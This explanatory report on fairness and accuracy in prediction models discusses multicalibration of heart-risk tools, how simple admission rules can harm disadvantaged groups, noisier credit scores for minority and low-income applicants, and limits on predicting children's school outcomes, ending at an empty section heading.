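When a model misjudges a group's risk, the obvious repair is to raise or lower all of the group's predictions until their average is right. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* (2024) did this for the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk in one large Californian health system by between 68 per cent for white women and 125 per cent for Black men. The averages improved in every group except white women, but the equations' ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones did not change. A group's average can also be right because errors within the group cancel out, as they do for the invented lender's applicants with a missed payment.

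Multicalibration is a more thorough version of the same repair. It works on the predictions of an existing model, as follows.

1. List the groups to protect, which may overlap, such as women, Black patients and Black women over 60. Divide the predictions into bands, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent.
2. For each combination of a group and a band, compare the average prediction with the share of people who had the outcome.
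3. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift the predictions of everyone in that combination by the size of the gap.
4. Check every combination again, and stop when no gap is larger than the tolerance.

The procedure has to repeat its corrections because groups overlap. Raising the predictions for Black patients also raises those for Black women, and the average prediction for women may then be too high.

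Shifting a combination's predictions by its gap makes the model more accurate on the training records, lowering its Brier score by the square of the gap times the combination's share of the people. The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually stop.

For the invented lender, the groups are "missed payment" and "no missed payment". People with a missed payment and a regular income have a prediction of 0.30 but default at a rate of 0.20, so the procedure lowers their predictions by 0.10. People with a missed payment and an irregular income have a prediction of 0.50 but default at a rate of 0.60, so it raises their predictions by 0.10. It corrects the two bands of people without a missed payment in the same way. After these four shifts, every prediction equals the true probability. The procedure in effect adds the interaction that the scorecard could not represent. However,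 it needs repayment records from people whom the scorecard would refuse, which a real lender may not have.

With small groups, the procedure can reintroduce estimation error. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) used a tolerance of one percentage point and ignored combinations with less than 0.1 per cent of the sample. In a sample of 100,000 patients, the smallest combination it would correct has 100 people. If their true rate is 0.20, the observed rate has a standard error of four percentage points, and many of the corrections would therefore reflect chance.

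### The test on heart and fracture risk

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested an adapted version of the procedure on patients of Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation. They applied it to the Pooled Cohort Equations, using data from 1,021,041 patients, and to FRAX, which estimates the risk of bone fracture, using data from 1,116,324. They defined the groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026) reports that each group had to have at least 5,000 people, and that Barda and colleagues used 70 per cent of the patients to learn the corrections and the other 30 per cent to measure the results.

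Before the correction, both tools were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many of the groups. Barda and colleagues measured how far each group's average prediction was from its observed rate, and how much this varied between groups. The correction reduced the variance by 98.8 per cent for the heart equations and by 94.3 per cent for FRAX. The standard deviation therefore fell to about a ninth of its former value for the heart equations and about a quarter for FRAX.

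This is strong evidence that the repair works for new patients from the same population, since the procedure had not seen the test records. Barda and colleagues had no outside population to test it on. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* that medical models often get worse when the place or time changes. Corrections learned from one health system's records could get worse in the same way.

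The corrections also can't be more accurate than the recorded outcomes. Before Israeli researchers had enough local cases to model the risk of dying from COVID-19, they used the same algorithm to match a baseline model to death rates reported from China. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020) explains that they matched the rates by age and sex but not by other illnesses, because they doubted the quality of those figures.

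*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) objects to any adjustment that ignores why a model is wrong about a group. Its examples include an older heart-disease model, which researchers adjusted for Japanese American men and Indigenous Australians without discussing what had caused the errors. The cause can determine whether predictions should be raised or lowered. If a group has fewer recorded heart attacks because its members reach hospital less often, multicalibration will lower their predictions, and some of them will miss treatment they need.

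### From a group to one patient

Multicalibration ensures that, among the people in a listed group who receive similar predictions, the average prediction is close to the observed rate. This is much stronger than being right on average for the whole population. If a Black woman over 60 receives a prediction of 8 per cent, then about 8 per cent of the Black women over 60 with similar predictions had an event, provided that her group was on the list and large enough.

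Her own true probability may still be quite different from the prediction. Suppose that 1,000 patients in one group have a prediction of 8 per cent. Half have healthy kidneys and a true risk of 4 per cent, and half have poor kidney function and a true risk of 12 per cent. About 80 will have an event, as predicted, so the group passes the check. With a cut-off of 7.5 per cent, all the patients with healthy kidneys receive a statin, while patients elsewhere with the same true risk and an accurate prediction of 4 per cent do not.

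Adding kidney function to the list of groups would correct this error, but each addition divides the patients more finely. With about a million patients and at least 5,000 in each group, Barda and colleagues could have used at most about 200 non-overlapping groups. The groups cannot shrink to a single patient, because whether one patient has a heart attack is weak evidence of whether that patient's risk was 4 or 12 per cent.

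## College admission without the essay: what a simpler rule costs

The newest heart-disease formula leaves out race, partly for fairness. Colleges and employers also leave out features, or sort people into a few broad categories, because a simple rule is cheaper to run and easier to explain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that such simplification makes decisions less accurate and harms disadvantaged groups. One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays.

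### Cells and averages

In the model, each applicant has a list of features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A true score f measures how well qualified the applicant is, and here it can stand for the chance of completing the degree. Applicants with the same features have the same f regardless of group. Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that go with a high f.

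A simple rule groups people who share the values of some features into a cell, ignores their other features, and gives each of them the cell's average f as a score. Dropping a feature or using a short decision tree produces such cells. The college admits people from the highest-scoring cell down, and draws lots within a cell if it cannot take everyone in it.

Suppose that 200 applicants have high grades, 100 from each group. A strong essay means f = 1.0 and a weak one means f = 0.5. In group A, 80 applicants have strong essays, and in group D, 40 do. If the college ignores essays, all 200 share one cell, and everyone scores

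(120 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.80

Nobody's true score is 0.80. The rule underrates the strong writers by 0.20 and overrates the weak ones by 0.30, an average squared error of 0.06. This is approximation error, because the college allows itself only rules that give all these applicants the same number, and 0.80 is the best such number. If it estimates the number from 100 past students, the standard error is 0.04, and with 10,000 it is 0.004. More records only bring the estimate closer to 0.80. (If the college stops collecting essays altogether, the same gap counts as noise.)

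### Forty places

Now suppose the college still ignores essays but takes group membership into account. Group A's average true score is 0.90 and group D's is 0.70, so a D applicant with a strong essay and a true score of 1.0 ranks below an A applicant with a weak essay and a true score of 0.5.

The table compares four ways of filling 40 places.

| What the college uses | Average true score of those admitted | Places for group D |
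|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 0.80 | 20 on average |
| Grades and group | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grades and everyone's essays | 1.00 | 13 on average |
| Grades, with D's strong essays in a separate cell | 1.00 | 40 |

In the last row, the college moves the 40 D applicants with strong essays into their own cell, which scores 1.0. The other 160 applicants stay together and score 0.75. Compared with using only grades, the average true score rises from 0.80 to 1.00, and D's share of the places rises from half to all. The new rule is also better if there are more places. With 100 places, the college would admit the same 40 people and draw lots for the other 60, so the average would be 0.85 instead of 0.80, and D would get about 62 places instead of 50.

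Reading everyone's essays is the obvious way to undo the simplification. It raises the average just as much, but group D loses places. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example, ranking everyone by true score also did not beat the simple rule on D's share. They had to separate out D's strongest applicants to improve both the average and D's share.

### Two theorems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan define efficiency as the average true score of the admitted applicants, and equity as the share of those applicants who belong to group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number. The theorems depend on four assumptions.

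1. The true score depends on the features and not on the group.
2. Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
3. The higher the true score, the higher the ratio of A members to D members. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 40 among strong writers and 20 to 60 among weak ones.
4. No two different mixtures of applicants have exactly the same average score by coincidence. Tiny changes to the scores are enough to ensure this.

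The improvement theorem states that every simple rule which merges applicants with different true scores can be strictly improved in both efficiency and equity. To prove it, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for applicants whose move up or down the ranking would improve both. If a cell (a set of applicants the rule merges) contains both groups, its best combination of features also occurs in the disadvantaged group, D. The D applicants with that combination score above the cell's average, so moving them up improves both efficiency and equity.

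The harder case is a rule in which every cell of unequal applicants contains only one group, like the rule that uses grades and group. The proof then needs a lemma that, for some combination of features, the rule scores the A applicants above the D applicants. In the example, strong writers score 0.90 in A and 0.70 in D. If their true score is at least as high as both, the college can move the D applicants up. If the true score is no higher than either, the college can move the A applicants down. If the true score is in between, the college can take some applicants from both groups and place them together at that score.

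The lemma would fail if D were worse off only on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which A's average true score is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has more of the very best applicants. A rule that uses one feature and group then scores D higher than A at both values of the feature, 0.825 to 0.72 at one and 0.05 to 0.047 at the other. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses within every subgroup. In this population, the simple rule cannot be strictly improved, and using group membership helps D. The weakest form of disadvantage under which the theorems still hold is an open question.

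Under the incentive theorem, if a rule ignores group membership and merges applicants with different true scores, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. Within any cell, A's members lean towards the higher true scores by the third assumption, so A's average is above D's. Splitting the cell therefore moves A's members up the ranking and D's members down. A college that ranked applicants by their true scores would gain nothing from knowing their group, but a college that drops the essays and cares only about efficiency has a reason to ask for it.

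The incentive can be strong enough to make group membership more useful than a real qualification. Suppose there are three skills and an applicant succeeds if they have at least two. Each A applicant has each skill with probability 0.9, and each D applicant with probability 0.1. If the college can record only one fact about each person and admits half of them, choosing by any one skill gives a success rate of 91 per cent. Choosing by group gives 97 per cent, although group membership has no effect on success once the skills are known.

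Neither theorem gives the size of the effect. The rule constructed in the proof of the improvement theorem often moves only a small fraction of the people with a given set of features, so applicants with identical files could get different scores at random. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, for a slightly wider class of rules than the simple ones, sometimes only such a lottery gives a strict improvement.

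### Fair to the group and fair to the applicant

Equity counts places, so a rule that admits only D applicants has perfect equity. We can also compare how each rule treats two strong writers, one from each group. If the college uses only grades, both have a 20 per cent chance of a place, and so does a weak writer. If it uses grades and group, the A applicant has a 40 per cent chance and the D applicant has none. If it reads everyone's essays, both have a 33 per cent chance and weak writers have none. If it puts D's strong essays in a separate cell, the D applicant is certain of a place and the A applicant has no chance. Of these rules, only reading everyone's essays gives both strong writers the same chance and favours them over weak writers.

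Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects that the equity measure may not rate a perfectly accurate rule as perfectly fair, though it should. Agarwal's alternative is a weighted sum of mistakes, in which rejecting a strong D applicant or accepting a weak A applicant counts at least as much as the opposite mistakes. With this measure, the improvement theorem holds without the third assumption. If all the weights are equal, the measure is equivalent to accuracy, and the last two rows of the table tie. If mistakes that hurt D weigh more, the separate cell scores better again, so the preference for D comes from the weights.

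Kleinberg and Mullainathan anticipate the objection that the better rule uses group membership. They reply that the groups need not be races and could be defined by region or schooling, which colleges often consider openly. If the groups are races, an American college can hardly adopt the rule in the last row, since the Supreme Court has ruled against race-based affirmative action in admissions.

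Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study a regulator who cares about each group's error rate and the gap between these rates. The regulator chooses which inputs a college may use, and the college chooses the most accurate rule. If the college may use group identity, banning any other input that would affect decisions leaves every such regulator worse off. If the college may not use group identity, banning test scores can be best for some regulators. The table shows a similar pattern for places. Dropping essays cuts D's places from 13 to none when the college knows the group, but raises them from 13 to 20 when it does not.

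The model also treats the pool of applicants as fixed, although requirements affect who applies. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, cite research finding that for every ten poor students with college-ready scores on the ACT, an American admissions test, another five would reach that level but take neither the ACT nor its rival, the SAT. In simulations based on applications to the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test sometimes improved academic merit, diversity and equal treatment of equally skilled students together, and sometimes worsened all three. Suppose the essay requirement in the example deters half of D's high-grade applicants. Only 20 strong writers from D then apply, and reading everyone's essays gives D an average of 8 places instead of 13.

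### Ban the box

Kleinberg and Mullainathan find a real parallel to the incentive theorem in "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the policies took effect. They varied whether the name was distinctively Black or white and whether the man had a felony conviction.

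Employers that asked about records were 63 per cent more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before the policies, white applicants to these employers received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, white applicants received 43 per cent more.

The direction of the change fits the theorem, but the cause may differ. In the model, employers know each group's true average. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. If so, accurate figures could shrink the new gap, though the theorem implies they would not remove it.

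The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* sums up the early studies as agreeing that applicants with records benefited from ban-the-box policies while employers relied more on racial stereotypes. It also notes a critique by the National Employment Law Project, which disputes these studies. In a policy brief, Agan and Starr conclude that banning the box is counterproductive on its own for reducing racial disparity, and suggest combining it with measures such as larger tax credits for hiring people with records.

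### Rules that add up points

Many real scoring rules, such as the Catalan scorecards and RisCanvi, are linear, and the theorems do not cover linear rules. A linear rule can give every applicant a different score, so it does not merge people into cells. It also does not necessarily assign people their true average. The invented lender's additive scorecard, for instance, predicts 0.30 for people who default at a rate of 0.20. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear rules as an open question, and Agarwal also notes the gap.

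Some evidence suggests that short additive rules can do similar harm. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examines scoring systems for predicting credit-card default. It proves that, on one dataset, every system with at most nine non-zero weights and performance within 10 per cent of the best achievable gives women the favourable prediction less often than men. The paper also shows that the range of achievable fairness narrows as the limit on the number of weights tightens.

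Results on other datasets vary. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on fairness and interpretability, describes an experiment that measured simplicity by the number of features. Whether simpler models were fairer depended on how strongly the protected characteristic was correlated with the outcome and with the other features. A decision-maker who has to keep a rule simple may still have a choice, since *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) finds that rule sets with nearly the best performance can differ in fairness.

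### Whether a college could learn the better rule

The theorems assume that the college knows f. A real college has to estimate it, and a simple rule may be more accurate because it has less to estimate. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the hypothesis class. As with the lender's additive model, the restriction can improve accuracy when records are few. When there are far more records than the larger class needs, it can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged.

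The better rule in the essay example is easy to learn, because with 100 past D students the gap of 0.50 between strong and weak writers has a standard error of about 0.06. Learning is harder when the college does not know which feature matters. Suppose there are ten yes/no features, which make 1,024 combinations, and the college has records of ten past D students for each. Suppose also that every combination has the same true score of 0.80. In about 110 of the combinations, all ten students will have completed their degrees by luck, since 0.8 to the power of 10 is 0.107. A college that moved these combinations to the top would be choosing D applicants at random while believing it had found the strongest.

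Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that learning methods often stop at a simple model to avoid fitting chance patterns, and they count the lost equity as a drawback. But when the detail a simple model leaves out is mostly chance, there is little equity to recover.

Simple rules can also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. If a standard conjecture about computation holds, no efficient method can reliably find an accurate rule of this form. Rewriting the rule as one long list of conditions makes the search feasible, but the data needed then grows with the cube of the number of features instead of in proportion to it.

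### How much accuracy simple models lose

Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Recent comparisons on tables of records mostly find that interpretable models lose little accuracy. *Explainable boosting machines* add up a separate curve for each feature, usually with a few interactions between pairs. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), such a model scored 0.8430 in predicting heart disease, against 0.8439 for one of the best boosted-tree methods and 0.8440 for a large pretrained model. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, and the pretrained model took 19 minutes.

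The loss is larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which reports an AUC of 0.917 for a complex model and 0.900 for an additive one. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so the additive model misorders 100 of every 1,000 such pairs and the complex model 83. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network that matched boosted trees on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. Its developers ran the comparison, so the result calls for some caution.

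These models are interpretable, but most are not simple in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense, because they keep all the features and give each one a flexible curve. Their small losses are therefore little evidence of how much would be lost by using a short decision tree or dropping essays.

It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model will do well. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or graduation, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

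### Checking and contesting a simple rule

The main argument for simple rules is that people can inspect them and object to them. Complex models usually need a separate explanation after the fact. Ferry and colleagues describe research in which such explanations made an unfair model look fair, and report that explanations are often less faithful for minority groups. Both problems are less likely with a rule that fits on one page.

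People do not always find simple models easier to understand, though. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied models for public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the interpretable models were no more explainable than the others.

A simple rule can also help only those who contest it. Suppose the college publishes its rule, and half of A's strong writers but only a quarter of D's ask it to read their essays. The college then has 40 proven strong writers from A and 10 from D for its 40 places. If it draws lots among them, D gets 8 places on average, compared with 13 if the college read every essay and 20 if nobody asked.

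## Credit scores and school grades: when the features say too little

The college that stopped reading essays could start again, but a lender often can't get more information about an applicant who has borrowed little. Lenders say such an applicant has a thin credit file. Even when the lender's model has no estimation error and no approximation error, the lender can refuse this applicant a loan they would have repaid.

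Suppose that 100 applicants have the same thin file, with one credit card, two years old, and no missed payments. Sixty of them have savings and default with probability 0.05. The other forty have none and default with probability 0.65. Credit files do not record savings, so for all 100

p(x) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.29

A lender that learns this number perfectly and refuses everyone above 0.25 will turn all of them away. It will approve an applicant whose ten-year file gives p(x) = 0.05, although the sixty savers are just as likely to repay.

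A saver with p(x) = 0.29 and another person with p(x) = 0.05 have different true probabilities given x, so the saver can hardly complain that people with the same true probability were treated differently. If the lender also recorded savings, z, the probability given both x and z would be 0.05 for both people, so who counts as similar depends on what the lender records.

The checks in earlier sections would not reveal the problem. Models trained on different samples would give these applicants the same predictions, 29 in 100 would default as predicted, and multicalibration would change nothing, since no listed group separates savers from the rest. The error is noise, and recording savings would reduce it and allow the savers to get loans.

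### How well credit scores predict

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how much less credit scores reveal about some groups of American mortgage applicants than about others. They linked the credit files of 50 million people to property deeds and a marketing database, and tested VantageScore 3.0, a rival of the better-known FICO score. They classified the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income, and inferred racial or ethnic minority status from names and addresses.

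Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at whether each applicant, approved or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on some other debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after applying. This is a rough substitute, because among approved applicants, only 42 per cent of those who fell that far behind on another debt also fell behind on the mortgage.

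The main measure was AUC, which was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, 7 per cent lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9 per cent lower. Among non-minority applicants, the score puts 137 of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter in the wrong order, compared with 195 among minority applicants.

A lower AUC does not by itself mean that the score is worse. Suppose half of one group has a true risk of 0.05 and half has 0.40, while another group is split evenly between 0.15 and 0.30. Both groups default at the same average rate, but a perfect predictor has an AUC of 0.75 in the first group and 0.61 in the second, because people with similar risks are harder to rank.

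### What causes the gap

Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would close the gap by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit file. The table compares the AUC of the commercial score with that of boosted decision trees on held-out records.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap by minority status | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
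| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Separate models help when the same entry in a credit file means different things in different groups. Here the models for each group used much the same features in much the same way, so splitting the data barely improved accuracy. Estimation error did not cause the accuracy gap between the groups either. When Blattner and Nelson cut the non-minority training sample to the size of the minority one, the AUC for non-minority applicants fell only from 0.887 to 0.884.

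The trees beat the commercial score by about six points in every group, probably in part because they can represent interactions between features, but most of the gap remained.

Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score also predicted less well for people with a serious past default, who were about twice as common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by the length of the file, whether it included a mortgage, and past defaults. Differences between groups in the mix of types accounted for 46 per cent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 per cent for low-income applicants.

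Most of the rest came from people with no past default. Among those with thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Among people with long files, a serious default and no mortgage, it was 0.709 and 0.705. The files are therefore worse at predicting a first default for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson think a likely reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, so more of their defaults follow from events that cannot be predicted from a credit file. Another possible reason is that minority applicants borrow more from payday lenders, which often do not report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson think this is less likely, and adding payday-loan records to their models did not shrink the gap.

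A second draft from 2021 divides the causes into approximation error, data error and irreducible error. Blattner and Nelson use "approximation error" more narrowly than this report does, mainly for the error from making two groups share a model. This report counts their data error and irreducible error as noise, because no function of the existing features would remove them. The second draft keeps the headline figures of the first. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* cites a 2024 version, but the figures given here are from 2021.

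### Can a better model make up for a thin file?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, which they present as contrary to Blattner and Nelson's. They trained a combination of a neural network and boosted trees on the credit files of a million American households, using only information that the law allows in a credit score. The model's average AUC was about 0.91, against 0.85 for a widely used commercial score. The model improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They attribute this to its better handling of thin files and past defaults.

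The two studies' findings differ less than this suggests. In Blattner and Nelson's table, too, the trees helped minority applicants slightly more than others, by 0.066 against 0.058. Albanesi and Vamossy emphasize the improvement, while Blattner and Nelson emphasize the gap that remained. Albanesi and Vamossy also had borrowers' zip codes but not their race, so their findings about minority borrowers are based on where people live.

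Albanesi and Vamossy's results show that a credit score can group together people whose credit files indicate different risks. The commercial score put 21 per cent of people in the "subprime" category, which had a default rate of 44 per cent. Of these people, 22 per cent defaulted at the 22 per cent rate typical of the category above, and another 15 per cent at the 68 per cent rate typical of the category below. Albanesi and Vamossy's model separated risks much better using credit files alone. Where it does so, the error comes from the score, and a lender can correct it without asking applicants for more information.

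The commercial score also gave more weight to the length of a person's credit history, which explained 15 per cent of the variation in its scores but only 8 per cent of the variation in the new model's rankings. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about Blattner and Nelson's study, a single late payment many years ago can do outsized damage to a thin file. So before a lender attributes a refusal to too little information in the file, it should check whether a richer model of the same file would have approved the applicant, though no such model exists for the sixty savers.

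### What equally precise scores would change

Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending to estimate how many refusals are due to imprecise scores. Each applicant has a creditworthiness θ, which the lender cannot see. The credit score is θ plus a random error, and the lender also has other information, such as income, which contains its own error. The lender knows how large these errors tend to be and combines the evidence with the average θ of the applicant's group. The less precise the evidence, the closer the lender's estimate of θ stays to the group average.

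They estimated that the variance of the score's error was 0.50 for non-minority applicants and 2.46 for minority applicants. The standard deviation was therefore √(2.46/0.50) ≈ 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

By their other estimates, a lender that had only the score would move its estimate 2 per cent of the way towards the group average for a non-minority applicant and 13 per cent of the way for a minority applicant, whose group average is also lower. For two equally good borrowers with θ = 5, one from each group, the lender's estimates, averaged over the random errors, would be 4.96 for the non-minority applicant and 4.48 for the minority applicant.

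To fit the model, Blattner and Nelson needed to estimate how much lenders can tell about applicants. They used the exams in which regulators check how much banks lend in poorer neighbourhoods. Banks lend more freely just before an exam, so the extra loans go to people who would otherwise have narrowly missed approval. Of the extra minority borrowers, 6.9 per cent defaulted, compared with 5.5 per cent of minority borrowers on average. For non-minority borrowers, the figures were 6.3 and 4.2 per cent. If lenders could tell nothing about applicants, the extra borrowers would default no more often than the others.

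They then asked what would happen if the scores of disadvantaged applicants became as precise as everyone else's and nothing else about the applicants changed.

| | Minority, now | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, now | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (%) | 37.4 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| Gap to the comparison group (points) | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Wrongly refused (%) | 9.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
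| Wrongly approved (%) | 14.1 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 5.5 |

Blattner and Nelson say that equal precision could cut gaps in approval by up to half. This is true for minority applicants, but the gap for low-income applicants hardly moved, even though their AUC was further behind. In the model's estimates, the score's error was only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for others, so equalising it changed little. But the true risks of low-income applicants were much closer to one another, which lowers the AUC of any score, as in the example with two groups.

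The estimate of 6.9 per cent is uncertain. Its standard error is 2.6 points, which is larger than its distance from the average of 5.5. The corresponding estimate for low-income borrowers, 13.8 per cent, has a standard error of 7.9 points. The model assumes that θ and the errors follow a normal distribution and that competing lenders just break even. Under the break-even assumption, lenders that make fewer bad loans can accept more applicants, which accounts for part of the rise in approvals.

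The exercise also does not show how to make scores more precise. People build a credit file by borrowing, which they cannot do if lenders refuse them. Blattner and Nelson call the result "credit score hysteresis", meaning that past disparities in access to credit persist through the files they leave behind. The invented lender in an earlier section never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid. Here the missing information also hurts the refused applicants, because their files will be just as thin when they apply to another lender.

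### Grades at fifteen

Collecting more information about each person may not make predictions accurate. Researchers who tried to predict how American children would do at school had thousands of facts about each family, and their predictions were still poor.

The data came from a study that followed thousands of families in large American cities who had a child around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes a competition that used these data. Researchers received 12,942 features for each of 4,242 families, nearly all recorded by the time the child was nine. For half of the families (2,121), they also received six outcomes from when the child was fifteen, such as average school grade and whether the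 family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

R-squared is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. For grades, the best of 160 teams reached 0.19, so its squared error was 19 per cent lower than if it had always guessed the average, and its typical error only 10 per cent lower. The best results for eviction and three of the other outcomes were about 0.05.

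A benchmark with four features did almost as well as the best submissions and beat many of the others. Three features described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but even the two sets of predictions that differed most were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The teams largely misjudged the same families, so switching to another team's model would rarely have corrected a bad prediction about a child.

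### Forty families

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They chose many of them because the child's grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. They divide the squared error into irreducible error, which is noise, and learning error, which is the sum of approximation error and estimation error.

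The interviews suggested several sources of noise, including events that happen too late to record. Bella's father died after the last survey her predictions could use, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school, and in the one term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he got 1.75. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

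Other facts could have been recorded, but nobody asked about them. When Lola was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents later took them both in. Her predicted grade was 3.04 and her actual grade was 3.75.

The third source is crude measurement. At nine, Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights, calls to the police and being thrown out of the house. The model had to treat her like every other child who chose that answer. It predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

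A school that offered extra help to children with a predicted grade below 2.5 would have missed Hennessey and Charles. With a better survey question, the school might have identified Hennessey. Nothing recorded at age nine could have identified Charles, so the school would have needed a later prediction or a teacher who noticed that he needed help.

Stories of this kind need some caution because people can usually find a reason for a surprising result. Children whose grades were exactly as predicted may also have lost a parent or had a kind neighbour. Lundberg and colleagues guarded against this by including some accurately predicted children and keeping the main interviewer unaware of the grades. But an interview cannot show the average grade among all children with Hennessey's answers. Some of the gap between 2.71 and 1.25 may be learning error, and the study does not estimate how much.

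### More features or more cases

Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions accurate. Different things mattered in each family, so they suspect that a much more accurate model would need even more features. But every added feature makes the learner's task harder.

With 33 yes/no features, there are about as many possible combinations as there are people alive. Nobody can observe the average outcome for each combination, so the learner has to assume something about how the features relate to the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allows only interactions between pairs. This leaves 1,000 unknown numbers for the features and 499,500 for the pairs, or about 236 for each of the 2,121 children. A learning method can assume that most of these numbers are zero, but it still has to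 identify the ones that are not.

A lender can calculate when a new feature would improve its predictions. Suppose it has n past borrowers with identical files, and a new yes/no feature would split them into two equal halves with default rates of 0.15 and 0.25. Without the feature, the lender predicts about 0.20 for everyone and is wrong by 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to its Brier score. With the feature, it estimates each rate from half as many borrowers, which adds about 0.16/n to the average squared error. The feature therefore improves the predictions only if n is more than about 64.

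If the lender uses nine yes/no features in every combination, it has 512 groups. It would need about 33,000 past borrowers for a tenth feature that splits each group in this way to be worth including. A feature unrelated to default adds just as much estimation error with no benefit, and the lender does not know in advance whether the new feature is related to default.

If a school or a lender adds both features and cases, noise falls but learning error may rise. Total error can rise or fall, depending on whether there are enough new cases to learn what the new features mean.

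The credit study and the grades study are at opposite ends of this trade-off. Blattner and Nelson had more than 1,600 applicants for every feature, and cutting the training sample barely mattered, so further gains have to come from new information. The grades competition had six features for every child, and adding questions to the survey without adding families might well have made the predictions worse. Lenders also predict something easier. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when a past outcome is a good guide to the same outcome later, as with missed payments, or when very little time passes before the outcome being predicted. They think most predictions about people's lives have neither advantage.

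### What "irreducible" depends on

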